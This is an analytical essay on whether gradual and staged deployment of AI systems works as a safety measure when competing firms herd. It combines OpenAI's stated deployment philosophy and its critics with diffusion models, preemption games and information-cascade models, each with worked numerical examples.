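# Competitive Herding in Technology Adoption and the Safety Case for Gradual Deployment

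## The argument for gradual deployment and what it assumes

Gradual deployment means putting artificial intelligence (AI) systems into use in steps. It takes two main forms. In iterative deployment, a developer releases a series of increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. In staged access, a developer gives one system to a small group first and widens access later. Developers defend both as safety measures, arguing that some problems appear only in real use and that it is better to find them while few people depend on the system and someone can still correct it.

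This defence works only if someone adopts early, runs into the problem and reports it before nearly everyone else has adopted. Competing firms may not leave enough time for that. In competitive herding, firms adopt sooner because their rivals have adopted or because they expect them to, and adoption dates bunch together. Economists have long studied when rivals adopt a new technology one after another and when they adopt in waves, and their findings bear on whether the safety argument holds.

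### OpenAI's case

The fullest statements of the argument come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In a statement to the US Senate, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI defined iterative deployment as "careful deployment of successively more powerful AI systems", which lets a developer learn from the risks and misuse it observes. OpenAI had begun giving outsiders access to GPT-3, an early language model, in June 2020. It did so through an application programming interface (API), a service that runs the model on the company's side and lets customers' software send it requests. About two years later, OpenAI reported that misuse had often differed from what its staff feared most, and that it could not have learned this without real-world use.

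In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems generally smarter than humans), OpenAI turned this experience into a policy. It argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it preferred "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" to planning without real-world experience. Deploying weaker systems first would also leave fewer situations in which society has only one chance to get things right. A gradual transition would give people time to try the systems themselves, economies time to adjust and governments time to write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) added that laboratory testing has limits because nobody can predict all the ways in which people will use or abuse a system. The company therefore released new systems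 to "a steadily broadening group of people".

By 2025 OpenAI had tied the argument to a view of how AI progresses. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two such views. If AGI arrives as a sudden jump, developers can only rehearse for that moment, and they treat current systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. If AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said it had moved from the first view to the second.

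The current wording puts more weight on the ability to pause or roll back a deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) followed limited internal use, during which a model built for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must pair testing with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause or roll back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows the same order, from contained research environments to monitored use inside the company and then to outside customers. Governments have also taken an interest in staged access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US administration asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

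Starting from a similar worry, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In its earlier texts, OpenAI counted on steady releases to provide time for learning, whereas in Amodei's account developers have to create that time.

### Three things that can be gradual

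Words like "gradual", "continuous" and "incremental" cover several things in these texts, and the argument looks stronger than it is when they run together.

Capability can grow in small steps from one model to the next. This mainly helps the developer, because lessons from the current model probably apply to a successor that differs only a little. Separately, a system can spread slowly among firms and people, which helps those who have not adopted it yet, because they can watch those who have. Competing developers can also reach the same capability at different times, and a wide gap gives the leader time to stop and fix something without losing its lead.

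None of these guarantees the others, as the release of ChatGPT in 2022 illustrates. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) that the release set off a massive increase in the use of language models and spending on them, and that this had little to do with whether progress in the underlying technology was continuous.

Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend that past data would suggest. That trend can be steep, so continuous progress can still be fast. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* makes this objection at length. The response is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and belongs to a series in which individual authors speak for themselves. OpenAI itself, in its 2025 text, expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s, with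 the transformation starting within a few years.

OpenAI has sounded less certain about the speed of adoption than about the shape of progress. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted that daily life would stay surprisingly constant because the way people live has a lot of inertia, and described an immense gap between what AI can do and what most people use it for. But it also set out two schools of thought. In the first, AI spreads like earlier technologies and society gets a chance to adapt. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads at unprecedented speed, and typical regulation cannot do much. OpenAI's own account therefore leaves open whether adoption will be slow, although its promise of time to adapt depends on that.

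### The premises and the timing condition

Written out, the argument for gradual deployment has four premises:

1. Some firms or people adopt well before the rest.
2. Problems show up among these early adopters.
3. News of the problems reaches the developer and those who have not yet adopted.
4. Later adopters can still hold back, and earlier ones can still reverse their choice at acceptable cost.

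Any one of the assumptions behind gradual deployment can fail even if the others hold. Early adopters are often skilled and forgiving, so a fault that hurts careless users may not appear among them. A small trial cannot reveal a harm that arises only when many adopters act at once. A firm embarrassed by a failure may not disclose it.

Whether a deployment can be reversed depends partly on how the model is released. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using two of its models. The company argued that this would have been impossible if it had widely released the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the hackers could then have run the models on their own hardware. A developer that offers a model only through an API can shut off access to it. That control is less help to an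 adopter that has rebuilt its work around the model and would have to rebuild it again.

Even if all four premises are true, events have to happen in the right order. Let D be the detection lag, the time from first use of the technology until someone recognises a problem with it. Let R be the response lag, the time from recognition until adopters or developers act. Let T be the time until most eventual adopters are using the technology. The timing premise then comes down to one condition:

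D + R < T

"Most" is an arbitrary threshold, and a more useful measure is often the share exposed, meaning the fraction of eventual adopters already using the technology when someone recognises the problem or acts on it. Half may be tolerable for a nuisance, but five per cent may be far too many for a fault that could shut down hospitals. The two sides of the condition are also not independent. A fault that strikes one user in a million can stay hidden until very many people use the system, so a slower rollout may lengthen D as well as T.

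### Objections and replies

Iterative deployment requires that people learn the lessons of one system before its more capable successor is released. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concluded that OpenAI was ignoring this requirement. He wrote that a developer following the argument would release a system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, had helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

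Alexander did not ask the company for its reasons but reconstructed three possible defences from debates he had heard. First, a careful developer with a two-year lead should save it until dangerous systems are close, because a pause then allows more useful research than a pause now. Second, fast progress today might use up the easy improvements in algorithms, so that later progress has to wait for bigger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Third, an early, frightening but survivable accident might prompt governments to act five years before the real danger instead of five months before it.

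He doubted all three. Leads had not lasted, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months. The safety researchers he spoke to were already fully occupied with existing systems. The plan also required companies to become cautious later, just when their products became most lucrative.

OpenAI's texts contain no direct reply, but in its 2023 statement the company promised to change its plans for continuous deployment "significantly" if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and in 2026 it moved somewhat towards waiting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, describes safeguards as guiding the pace of development. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people,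 and proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, read this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Neither wait depends on Alexander's test of how well adopters have coped with the last model. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which may explain why such waits stay short.

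Lessons from one model may also not apply to the next. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He adds that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from their predecessors. OpenAI's 2025 text partly concedes the point, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The failures the company described in July 2026 came from a model so persistent that tests designed for shorter tasks predicted its behavior poorly. Mowshowitz counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible jumps between models so far. He supports iterative deployment for now, provided developers use it partly to find out when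 to stop.

Trager's remark favours frequent releases and Alexander's favours long gaps between them. The two are compatible if one measures gains in capability instead of counting releases. The gain that matters is the one that occurs during one detection lag plus one response lag. People learn little more from ten small releases in that time than from a single large one if nobody has yet understood what went wrong with the first small one.

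OpenAI and Miles Brundage, who later headed its policy research, disagree about why the company released GPT-2 cautiously. OpenAI announced the language model, which could write several coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. Fearing misuse, it released a small version first and the full model months later. The 2025 text attributes this caution to the view that AGI would arrive suddenly, which the company has since given up. Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release, objected that none of the caution rested on that view. He said the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He feared that the company's retelling would shift the burden of proof, so that developers keep shipping unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request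 for comment.

The documents support Brundage. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI had described a "staged release" meant to give people time to assess the models and evaluate the effects after each stage, and said that the absence of significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so each stage was irreversible, but the early stages were small and OpenAI used what it observed to decide whether to proceed to the next. OpenAI's July 2026 wording, which describes limited use first and wider access only after checks, is closer to what the company did with GPT-2 than to its 2025 account of why it did so.

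All of this assumes that people will be able to learn from a first failure. The MIRI response denies this for the most capable systems. It argues that scientific honour does not oblige anyone to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone, and that a company that thinks its product could cause human extinction has to demonstrate that it will not. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help control still more capable AI, but the response objects that nobody knows how far the level of ability needed for that is from the level at which a system could cause a catastrophe. In terms of the premises, the objection is that reversal fails with the first adopter and no value of T is long enough.

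OpenAI accepts part of this. It wrote in 2025 that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them, and that for riskier models it may test in secure settings, restrict access to trusted users or release only what the AI has developed, not the AI itself. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone will recognise the dangerous level before reaching it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, made a milder version of the objection to Nolan: gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. Any harm then falls on early adopters and the people around them, and everyone else learns from it.

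### How technologies spread

How long T lasts depends on how a technology spreads. The share of eventual adopters who have taken it up usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and flattening as few potential adopters remain. The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) made this pattern widely known, divided adopters by timing into innovators (the first 2.5 per cent), early adopters (the next 13.5 per cent), an early majority (34 per cent), a late majority (34 per cent) and laggards (the last 16 per cent). Gradual deployment relies on the innovators and early adopters, who make up the first 16 per cent, to find problems for the other 84 per cent.

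In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a compact model of the curve, which he fitted to sales of consumer durables. Let F(t) be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. Anyone who has not yet adopted does so at the rate

p + q × F(t)

The parameter p stands for independent adoption, the pull of price, advertising or plain usefulness, which works even when nobody else has adopted. The parameter q stands for imitation, and its effect grows with the share who have already adopted. Multiplying this rate by the share still to adopt gives the speed of diffusion:

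dF/dt = (p + q × F(t)) × (1 − F(t))

Starting from zero adopters, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

It has the S shape whenever q is larger than p. Half of all eventual adopters are on board after T = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q), and putting D + R in place of t gives the share exposed when someone acts. The values p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year are typical for consumer durables. They serve here only to show how the model behaves:

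| Parameters | Years until half have adopted | Share exposed, D + R = 2 years | Share exposed, D + R = 4 years | Share exposed, D + R = 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | 6.6 | 9% | 23% | 44% |
| Imitation doubled (q = 0.76) | 4.2 | 13% | 46% | 81% |
| Independent adoption doubled (p = 0.06) | 4.8 | 16% | 40% | 64% |

Stronger imitation does little damage if people find and fix the problem within two years, because adoption has barely begun to accelerate by then. If they take four years, stronger imitation doubles the share exposed. When the fix takes only two years, stronger independent adoption does more harm than stronger imitation, because it increases adoption in the early period, when problems are supposed to come to light.

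### Herding and common shocks

The Bass model describes how adoption dates bunch without explaining why. A large q may mean that people hear of a product from their friends, that firms learn from each other's results, that firms fear falling behind, or none of these. Suppose that firms differ in how much they would gain from a technology, that most firms' gains are near the average, and that the price falls steadily. Each firm buys once the price drops below its gain. A few buy early, then many, then a few again, so total adoption follows an S-curve even though no firm has responded to another. Fitting the Bass model to those dates would still give a positive q.

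Competitive herding occurs when a firm adopts a technology earlier than it would have if its rivals had not adopted it. Firms can also adopt together without reacting to one another, because of a common shock such as a price cut, a new regulation or the release of a better model. Herding and common shocks can produce identical adoption curves, in which case the same share of firms is exposed to the technology at any given moment.

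Herding and common shocks call for different remedies, though. When firms adopt a technology because their rivals do, a firm that waits eases the pressure on the others, so a warning or rule that holds back a few leaders can slow the whole industry. If the firms are instead responding to a common shock, holding one back doesn't affect the rest, and only a change in the shared cause will slow them.

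In AI, herding and common shocks can occur together. Developers herd when they rush a release because a competitor is about to publish. The release is then a common shock to adopters, because every customer can get the same model on the same day. Staged access spreads out the shock by giving customers the model at different times, provided that those who have to wait cannot buy something comparable from a rival developer in the meantime.

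## Models of rivalry: when competitors adopt one by one and when together

Economists who model rivalry usually treat adoption as each firm's choice of when to buy a new technology whose price falls every year. A firm that waits pays less, but it goes without the extra profit in the meantime, and a rival may adopt first. In the basic models, the firms are identical and all of them know what the technology is worth. Differences between firms and news about the technology therefore can't explain whether they adopt years apart or all on the same day.

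### Dates fixed in advance

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, modeled two firms that learn of a cost-saving innovation. Each chooses its adoption date at the start and keeps to it. This amounts to assuming that neither firm learns of its rival's move in time to respond, as Hoppe (2002) explains in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of these models.

The result depends on the first adopter gaining more than the second, which is plausible for a cost-saving technology. The first adopter can undercut its rival and take some of its customers, while the second only catches up. A price low enough to justify the first purchase is therefore still too high for the second, so the firms adopt in sequence even though they are identical. The first adopter ends up with the higher profit. Reinganum's *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (1981) extends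 the result to many firms, which still adopt one by one even as their number grows without limit.

Quirmbach (1986), in *The Diffusion of New Technology and the Market for an Innovation*, later showed that competitors adopt at different times even without strategic thinking, as long as later adopters gain less and pay less.

A numerical example makes this model easier to compare with its successors. The interest rate is 10 per cent a year, and the cost of adopting in year t, discounted to the present, is 20e^(−0.2t). The price starts at 20 and falls by about a tenth a year, and discounting accounts for the rest of the decline. The technology earns 1.0 a year for a firm that has it alone and 0.5 a year for each firm once both have it. A firm without it earns nothing extra, whatever its rival does.

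If x = e^(−0.1t) is today's value of one dollar paid in year t, the discounted cost is 20x², and a profit of 0.5 a year from year t onwards is worth 5x. The second adopter maximizes 5x − 20x² by choosing x = 1/8, which is year 20.8. The same calculation with a profit of 1.0 a year gives x = 1/4, or year 13.9, for the first adopter. In present value, the first adopter makes 0.63 and the second makes 0.31.

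### When firms can answer each other

The follower has no reason to accept this, because if firm A plans to adopt in year 13.9, firm B can get more than 0.31 by adopting just before. A can anticipate this and plan to adopt even earlier. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed this problem for firms that see each other's moves and cannot commit to a date. With two firms, the planned date of first adoption keeps moving earlier until adopting first is worth no more than adopting second.

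That gives an equation. Let x stand for the leader's date and y for the next adopter's, and let P be the yearly profit the leader earns in between. Leading and following pay the same when the extra profit equals the extra cost of buying early:

10P × (x − y) = 20x² − 20y²

Dividing both sides by 20(x − y) leaves x + y = P/2. P is 1.0, and y is still 1/8 because the follower has nobody left to race and picks its best date. So x = 3/8, and the leader adopts in year 9.8 instead of 13.9. Both firms now make 0.31, because the higher price of adopting earlier uses up the leader's whole advantage.

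At least with two firms, preemption helps gradual deployment. The leader adopts earlier while the follower's date stays the same, so the gap between them grows from about 7 years to 11. This gives the follower more time to learn of a fault before it adopts. Racing differs from herding in this case because rivalry moves the adoption dates further apart.

### Waiting together

Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to adopt late and together. This outcome requires that a firm lose business when its rival adopts, so the example so far cannot produce it.

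Suppose instead that both firms earn 2.0 a year with the old technology. A lone adopter earns 3.0 and pushes its rival down to 1.7, and once both have adopted, each earns 2.5. The adoption cost is as before. If the firms race, one adopts in year 8.0 and the other in year 16.1, and each ends up 0.55 worse off than if the technology didn't exist. But they can also both wait until year 20.8 and gain 0.31 each. A firm that adopted earlier would gain at most 0.25, since its rival would follow in year 16.1, so neither has a reason to. If a lone adopter earned 3.2, however, adopting earlier would be worth 0.40, and the firms would no longer both wait.

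Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, report Fudenberg and Tirole's view that when firms could end up either in a race or in an equilibrium better for everyone, the better equilibrium is a natural focal point. That seems reasonable for two firms that know each other well. It is less convincing when either suspects the other of preparing to race, because the race is also an equilibrium and the suspicion is enough to start it.

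Joint late adoption provides no early warning, because no firm adopts before the others. It does leave more years for testing outside commercial use. It is not competitive herding as defined here, because no firm has moved its adoption date earlier.

### Three firms and two good places

With three or more firms, adoption dates can be both earlier and bunched together. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) keeps the assumption that each adoption makes the next one less valuable. It also rules out accidental joint adoption by letting only one firm adopt when two move at the same instant and one of them would regret it. Preemption alone can still lead firms to adopt simultaneously.

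If we add a third firm to the first example, yearly profits are 1.1 for a lone adopter, 1.0 each for two adopters and 0.5 each for three. We can solve this case by working backwards.

The last firm has nobody left to race and adopts in year 20.8, as before. The race for second place is exactly the two-firm race already solved: a firm in second place earns 1.0 a year until the last firm arrives, so x + 1/8 = 1/2 and the date is year 9.8. For first place, the profit is 1.1 and the next adopter's date is x = 3/8, so the condition becomes

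x + 3/8 = 0.55

and x = 0.175. That corresponds to year 17.4, long after the second adoption, which is impossible for a firm that is supposed to be first. So there is no earlier date at which going alone pays. A firm that adopted one year ahead of the others would earn about 0.43 in extra profit and pay about 0.62 more for the technology.

No firm wants to adopt before year 9.8, but from then on a firm that waits risks being third, and only the first two places are good. Two firms therefore adopt together in year 9.8, and the last follows in year 20.8. Each firm makes 0.31.

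If the lone adopter's profit rises to 1.8, the condition for first place becomes x + 3/8 = 0.9, so x = 0.525 and the first firm adopts in year 6.4. A year as the only adopter is then worth about 0.71, more than its cost of 0.62. The second and third firms still adopt in years 9.8 and 20.8. The first two firms adopt together when the lone adopter's profit is below 1.5, the level at which their adoption dates coincide at x = 3/8.

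A fiercer race for second place brings the second adoption forward. The first adopter then has less time alone with the technology, so going first is less attractive. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler state their general condition as profits being "sufficiently close", but they need not be very close. In the example, a lone adopter could earn almost 50% more than each of two adopters, and still no firm would choose to go first alone. In one of their own numerical cases, the profits are 440, 300 and 150, and the first two firms also cluster. They stop clustering only when the middle figure drops below about 280.

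With more firms, clusters can be larger and can form anywhere in the sequence except at its end. In the paper's five-firm example, all five adopt on separate dates when the profit per firm with three adopters is 300. If that profit rises to 316 and everything else stays fixed, the first three adopt at the same time.

These results also make adoption data harder to interpret. Researchers in several field studies found that firms adopt faster after a rival has, and they tended to attribute this to learning or to some benefit of having other adopters. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out that preemption can produce the same pattern without either. If firms are racing, though, a cluster of adoptions does put an upper limit on the profit from being the only adopter. An observer who saw two firms adopt together in year 9.8, and knew the costs, could infer that this profit was at most 1.5.

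### How much warning is left

The table compares adoption dates in the two races with the dates the same firms would choose if they had to commit in advance. It also includes two variations.

| Case | First firm adopts | Second | Third | Years from first to second | Years from second to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone profit 1.1, dates fixed in advance | 12.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Lone profit 1.1, race | 9.8 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 0 | 11.0 |
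| Lone profit 1.8, dates fixed in advance | 8.0 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Lone profit 1.8, race | 6.4 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 3.4 | 11.0 |
| Lone profit 1.1, race, third firm earns 0.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 16.1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Lone profit 1.1, race, price falls by 63% a year | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0 | 1.2 |

When firms adopt in a cluster, two thirds of the industry is exposed on the first day. T is then zero, so the timing condition D + R < T fails however quickly people find problems (D) and fix them (R). If the profit from adopting alone is 1.8, one firm again adopts first, and the second has 3.4 years to hear of any trouble before it follows.

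The third firm, however, adopts 11 years after the cluster, so even a very slow warning reaches it in time. The race improves its position. For example, a fault might take nine years to surface and be dealt with. With a lone profit of 1.1 and adoption dates fixed in advance, all three firms are using the technology before the nine years are up. In the race, one firm still hasn't adopted it by then. This kind of rivalry makes warnings that would have come quickly less useful, but it can help with slow ones.

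I would not lean on the 11 years, though.

These results depend on the third and last firm earning only half as much as the second, which makes it willing to wait for a much lower price. If the third firm would earn 0.8, the gap shrinks to about four years. The results depend even more on how slowly the price falls. When it drops by 63 per cent a year instead of 10 per cent, the cluster forms in year 2.5 and the last firm follows 1.2 years later. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's five-firm case, profits also fall little, from 340 to 270, and the price drops quickly, by about a third a year. In the solution with a cluster of three, all five firms adopt within roughly seven months.

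Under staged access, the developer decides which customers get a system and when, so they can't race each other to adopt it. The developer can create a single first adopter where competition would have led several firms to adopt at about the same time. Regulation can also weaken a race without setting dates. Hoppe cites work by Michael Riordan showing that price and entry rules may slow adoption by making preemption less rewarding.

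### Network benefits and secrecy

In the models so far, each adoption makes the technology less valuable to the next firm. Sometimes adoption can also make it more valuable, as when a communications system becomes more useful as it gains users. If this benefit is strong enough to make a firm more inclined to adopt once its rival has, the effect is called strategic complementarity. *Networks, Options and Preemption* (Mason and Weeds, 2000) adds such benefits to a two-firm race with uncertain returns. The firms can then adopt together, later than the leader would in the corresponding race but earlier than the follower would. Network benefits can therefore delay the first use of a technology but bring forward the date by which every firm has it.

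Joint adoption requires fairly demanding conditions. Mason and Weeds (2009) found in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* that its benefits must be large relative to any lasting advantage of being first, and that returns must be uncertain enough. In one of their numerical cases, joint adoption becomes possible only when the yearly volatility of returns exceeds about 34 per cent. An equilibrium in which the firms adopt in sequence always exists too.

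In their analysis, a firm without rivals waits longer the more uncertain its returns are, and there is no limit to how long. When firms fear preemption, the leader's wait is more limited. For one set of values, it never holds out for more than four times the break-even return, however uncertain the market. Uncertainty therefore delays firms less when they are racing, which weakens the hope that doubts about a new technology will slow its first adopters.

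Timing also depends on what firms know about each other. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, studied two firms that keep improving an invention until one of them files for a patent and ends the game. If each can see the other's progress, both become willing to file with smaller and smaller inventions for fear of being beaten. Secrecy reduces that fear, so the first filing comes later on average. But each firm still grows more worried over time that the other is about to file, and settles for a smaller invention.

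This game fits AI developers deciding when to release a model better than it fits their customers. It suggests that openness about progress may hasten releases. Gradual deployment needs openness about faults, but a disclosure rule could easily bring both kinds. The game ends at the first move, so it does not cover how soon others follow. Two related models reach similar conclusions about racing. Hendricks, in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, found that firms unsure of a rival's ability to innovate always keep some of the gains from waiting. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, found that racing tends to waste less when firms do not know whether they have a competitor.

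### Assumptions that matter for AI

The three main models suit a machine tool better than an AI system because they assume that everyone knows from the start what the technology is worth. The first adopter therefore discovers nothing, and the last is waiting only for a lower price. A warning could arrive in the years between them, but the models give no reason to think that anyone would produce one or heed it. Firms that hold back to learn from others decide when to adopt on a different basis.

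In these models, adoption is also irreversible. In practice, a firm that can cancel a subscription is less exposed than one that has bought a steel furnace, and a cluster of such firms could drop the technology together if a fault were found. But an easy exit also makes early adoption less risky, so firms may start adopting sooner. Which effect is larger depends on how much of their work the firms have rebuilt around the system by the time the fault is found.

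The technology in these models gets cheaper over time but not better, whereas an AI customer who waits a year gets a better system. Hoppe describes work with Ulrich Lehmann-Grube on firms that choose when to launch a product whose quality improves with time. The firms still race if the improvement costs nothing, but if each must pay heavily for research while it waits, the second to launch does better and both hold back. Frontier AI developers pay heavily for research, which would favour holding back, but those that fund each release with revenue from the last differ from the firms in that model.

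Finally, the only payoffs in these models are the firms' own profits. The race in the two-firm example wastes money, and the firms bear that loss. If the technology harmed patients, borrowers or bystanders, the adoption dates above would not change, because no firm would take that harm into account.

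## Models of learning from others: waiting, sudden waves and bad news

Few firms know in advance what a new technology will be worth to them, but they can learn from a rival's decision to buy it and from what happens to the rival afterwards. Economists usually study this learning separately from competition for customers. They assume that a firm's profit depends on how good the technology is and not on who else has it, so firms matter to each other only as sources of information.

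### Following earlier choices

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 diners choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private tip, which may be wrong, and sees where earlier arrivals went. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one diner whose tip favours A arrives first and goes there. The second diner infers this tip from the first diner's choice. It cancels her own, leaving only A's slight initial advantage, so she goes to A as well. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

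An information cascade is a run of identical choices in which people follow earlier choices and disregard their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that cascades almost always form when many people choose in turn and see only what those before them chose.

In their simplest model, applied to firms, a technology is equally likely to be worth adopting or not, and each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Firm 1 follows its trial. Firm 2 does the same if its trial agrees with firm 1's choice, and tosses a coin if the two conflict. Both adopt 59.5 per cent of the time if the technology is good and 19.5 per cent of the time if it is bad, so when firm 3 sees both adopt, it puts the chance of a good technology at 75 per cent. If its own trial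 goes badly, that chance drops to 57 per cent, which is still above half, so firm 3 adopts anyway. Firm 4 therefore learns nothing about firm 3's trial from its choice, and is in the same position as firm 3 was.

The probability that a cascade has started is 79 per cent after two firms have chosen and 96 per cent after four. One cascade in four leads firms to the wrong choice. The ten-thousandth firm knows no more than the third did, and it chooses correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if it had decided alone. If the firms had published their trial results, later firms would almost certainly have chosen correctly.

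A cascade rests on little evidence, so a small amount of new evidence can break it. In this example, an unfavourable public report that is right only 57 per cent of the time is enough to make the next firm consult its own trial again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. One public report per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98.

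An early public report can do harm, though. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives an example in which a report with 71 per cent accuracy comes out before any firm has chosen. Every firm follows the report and ignores its own trial, so later firms are right 71 per cent of the time instead of 75. A developer that publishes one mediocre evaluation on launch day could have this effect.

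Cascades also depend on choices being limited to a few options. A firm that decides how many licences to buy reveals more about its evidence than one that only decides whether to buy. When choices can vary continuously, cascades usually do not form.

Managers may also imitate one another to protect their reputations. In a model by Scharfstein and Stein (1990), which Banerjee contrasts with his own, a manager may copy another to convince an employer of their good judgment, even when there are only two managers. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who put off abandoning failed projects because they want to appear competent. When a public shock forces a few projects to close regardless of who runs them, many other managers close theirs too, to blend in. Such motives lengthen the response lag,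 since firms that already know of a fault may wait to act until others do.

### Waiting to see who moves

In the models so far, firms decide in a fixed order. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, let them choose when to act. Some firms have an opportunity to invest, and each firm knows only whether it has one itself. Opportunities are more common when investment is profitable, so each investment is encouraging news for the other firms. A firm that waits earns its profit later but first sees how many others invest.

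In equilibrium, each firm with an opportunity may randomize, investing in a given round with some probability and otherwise waiting. If all of them invested now, a firm could learn nearly everything by waiting one round, so nobody would want to go first. If none invested, there would be nothing to learn from waiting. The equilibrium probability makes investing and waiting equally attractive.

Suppose the market is equally likely to be good or bad. In a good market, 70 per cent of firms have an opportunity, and in a bad one 30 per cent do. Investing costs 0.6 and returns 1 in a good market and nothing in a bad one. A firm with an opportunity therefore puts the chance of a good market at 70 per cent and expects to gain 0.1 by investing at once. Waiting one round costs it a tenth of what it would earn.

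In a large industry with these numbers, an average of 0.9 firms invest in the first round if the market is good and 0.4 if it is bad. These averages are the same for a thousand firms as for a million. Chamley and Gale found that this holds generally, because beyond a certain industry size, additional firms only add to the number waiting.

What the whole industry does then depends on a few decisions. If no firm invests, confidence falls to 58 per cent, which is too low to justify the cost, and investment stops for good. This happens in the first round in 39 per cent of good markets. If one firm invests, confidence rises to 76 per cent, and in a good market about two more invest in the next round. If three firms invest in the first round, confidence reaches 95 per cent and every other firm with an opportunity invests in the second.

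On average, firms gain nothing from waiting. Each still expects 0.1, the same as if it could not see the others. Chamley and Gale found that delay uses up the whole benefit of learning from other firms. Faster reactions do not help either. If rounds are so short that waiting costs only 1 per cent, the share of good markets that collapse in the first round rises from 39 to 46 per cent. The collapses disappear when rounds are long enough. *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision* (Nica, 2011) explains that at least one firm must invest in each round to keep the process going, so with very short rounds the process ends almost immediately.

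Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, assumed instead that some firms have better evidence than others and that each knows only the quality of its own. A firm with better evidence has less to learn from the rest, so all the firms wait until the best-informed one invests, and then the others copy it at once. If that firm's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, the whole industry is wrong 20 per cent of the time, however much the other firms know between them. Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, corrected part of this result by showing that the cascade occurs only when the cost of investing is relatively extreme. The delay remains in the corrected version.

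Slow early adoption therefore does not show that later adoption will be slow. Few firms may want the technology, or most may want it and be waiting for someone else to go first, and an outside observer cannot tell which until the wave begins. A smooth S-curve fitted to the first few adopters in either model would badly underestimate how quickly the rest could follow.

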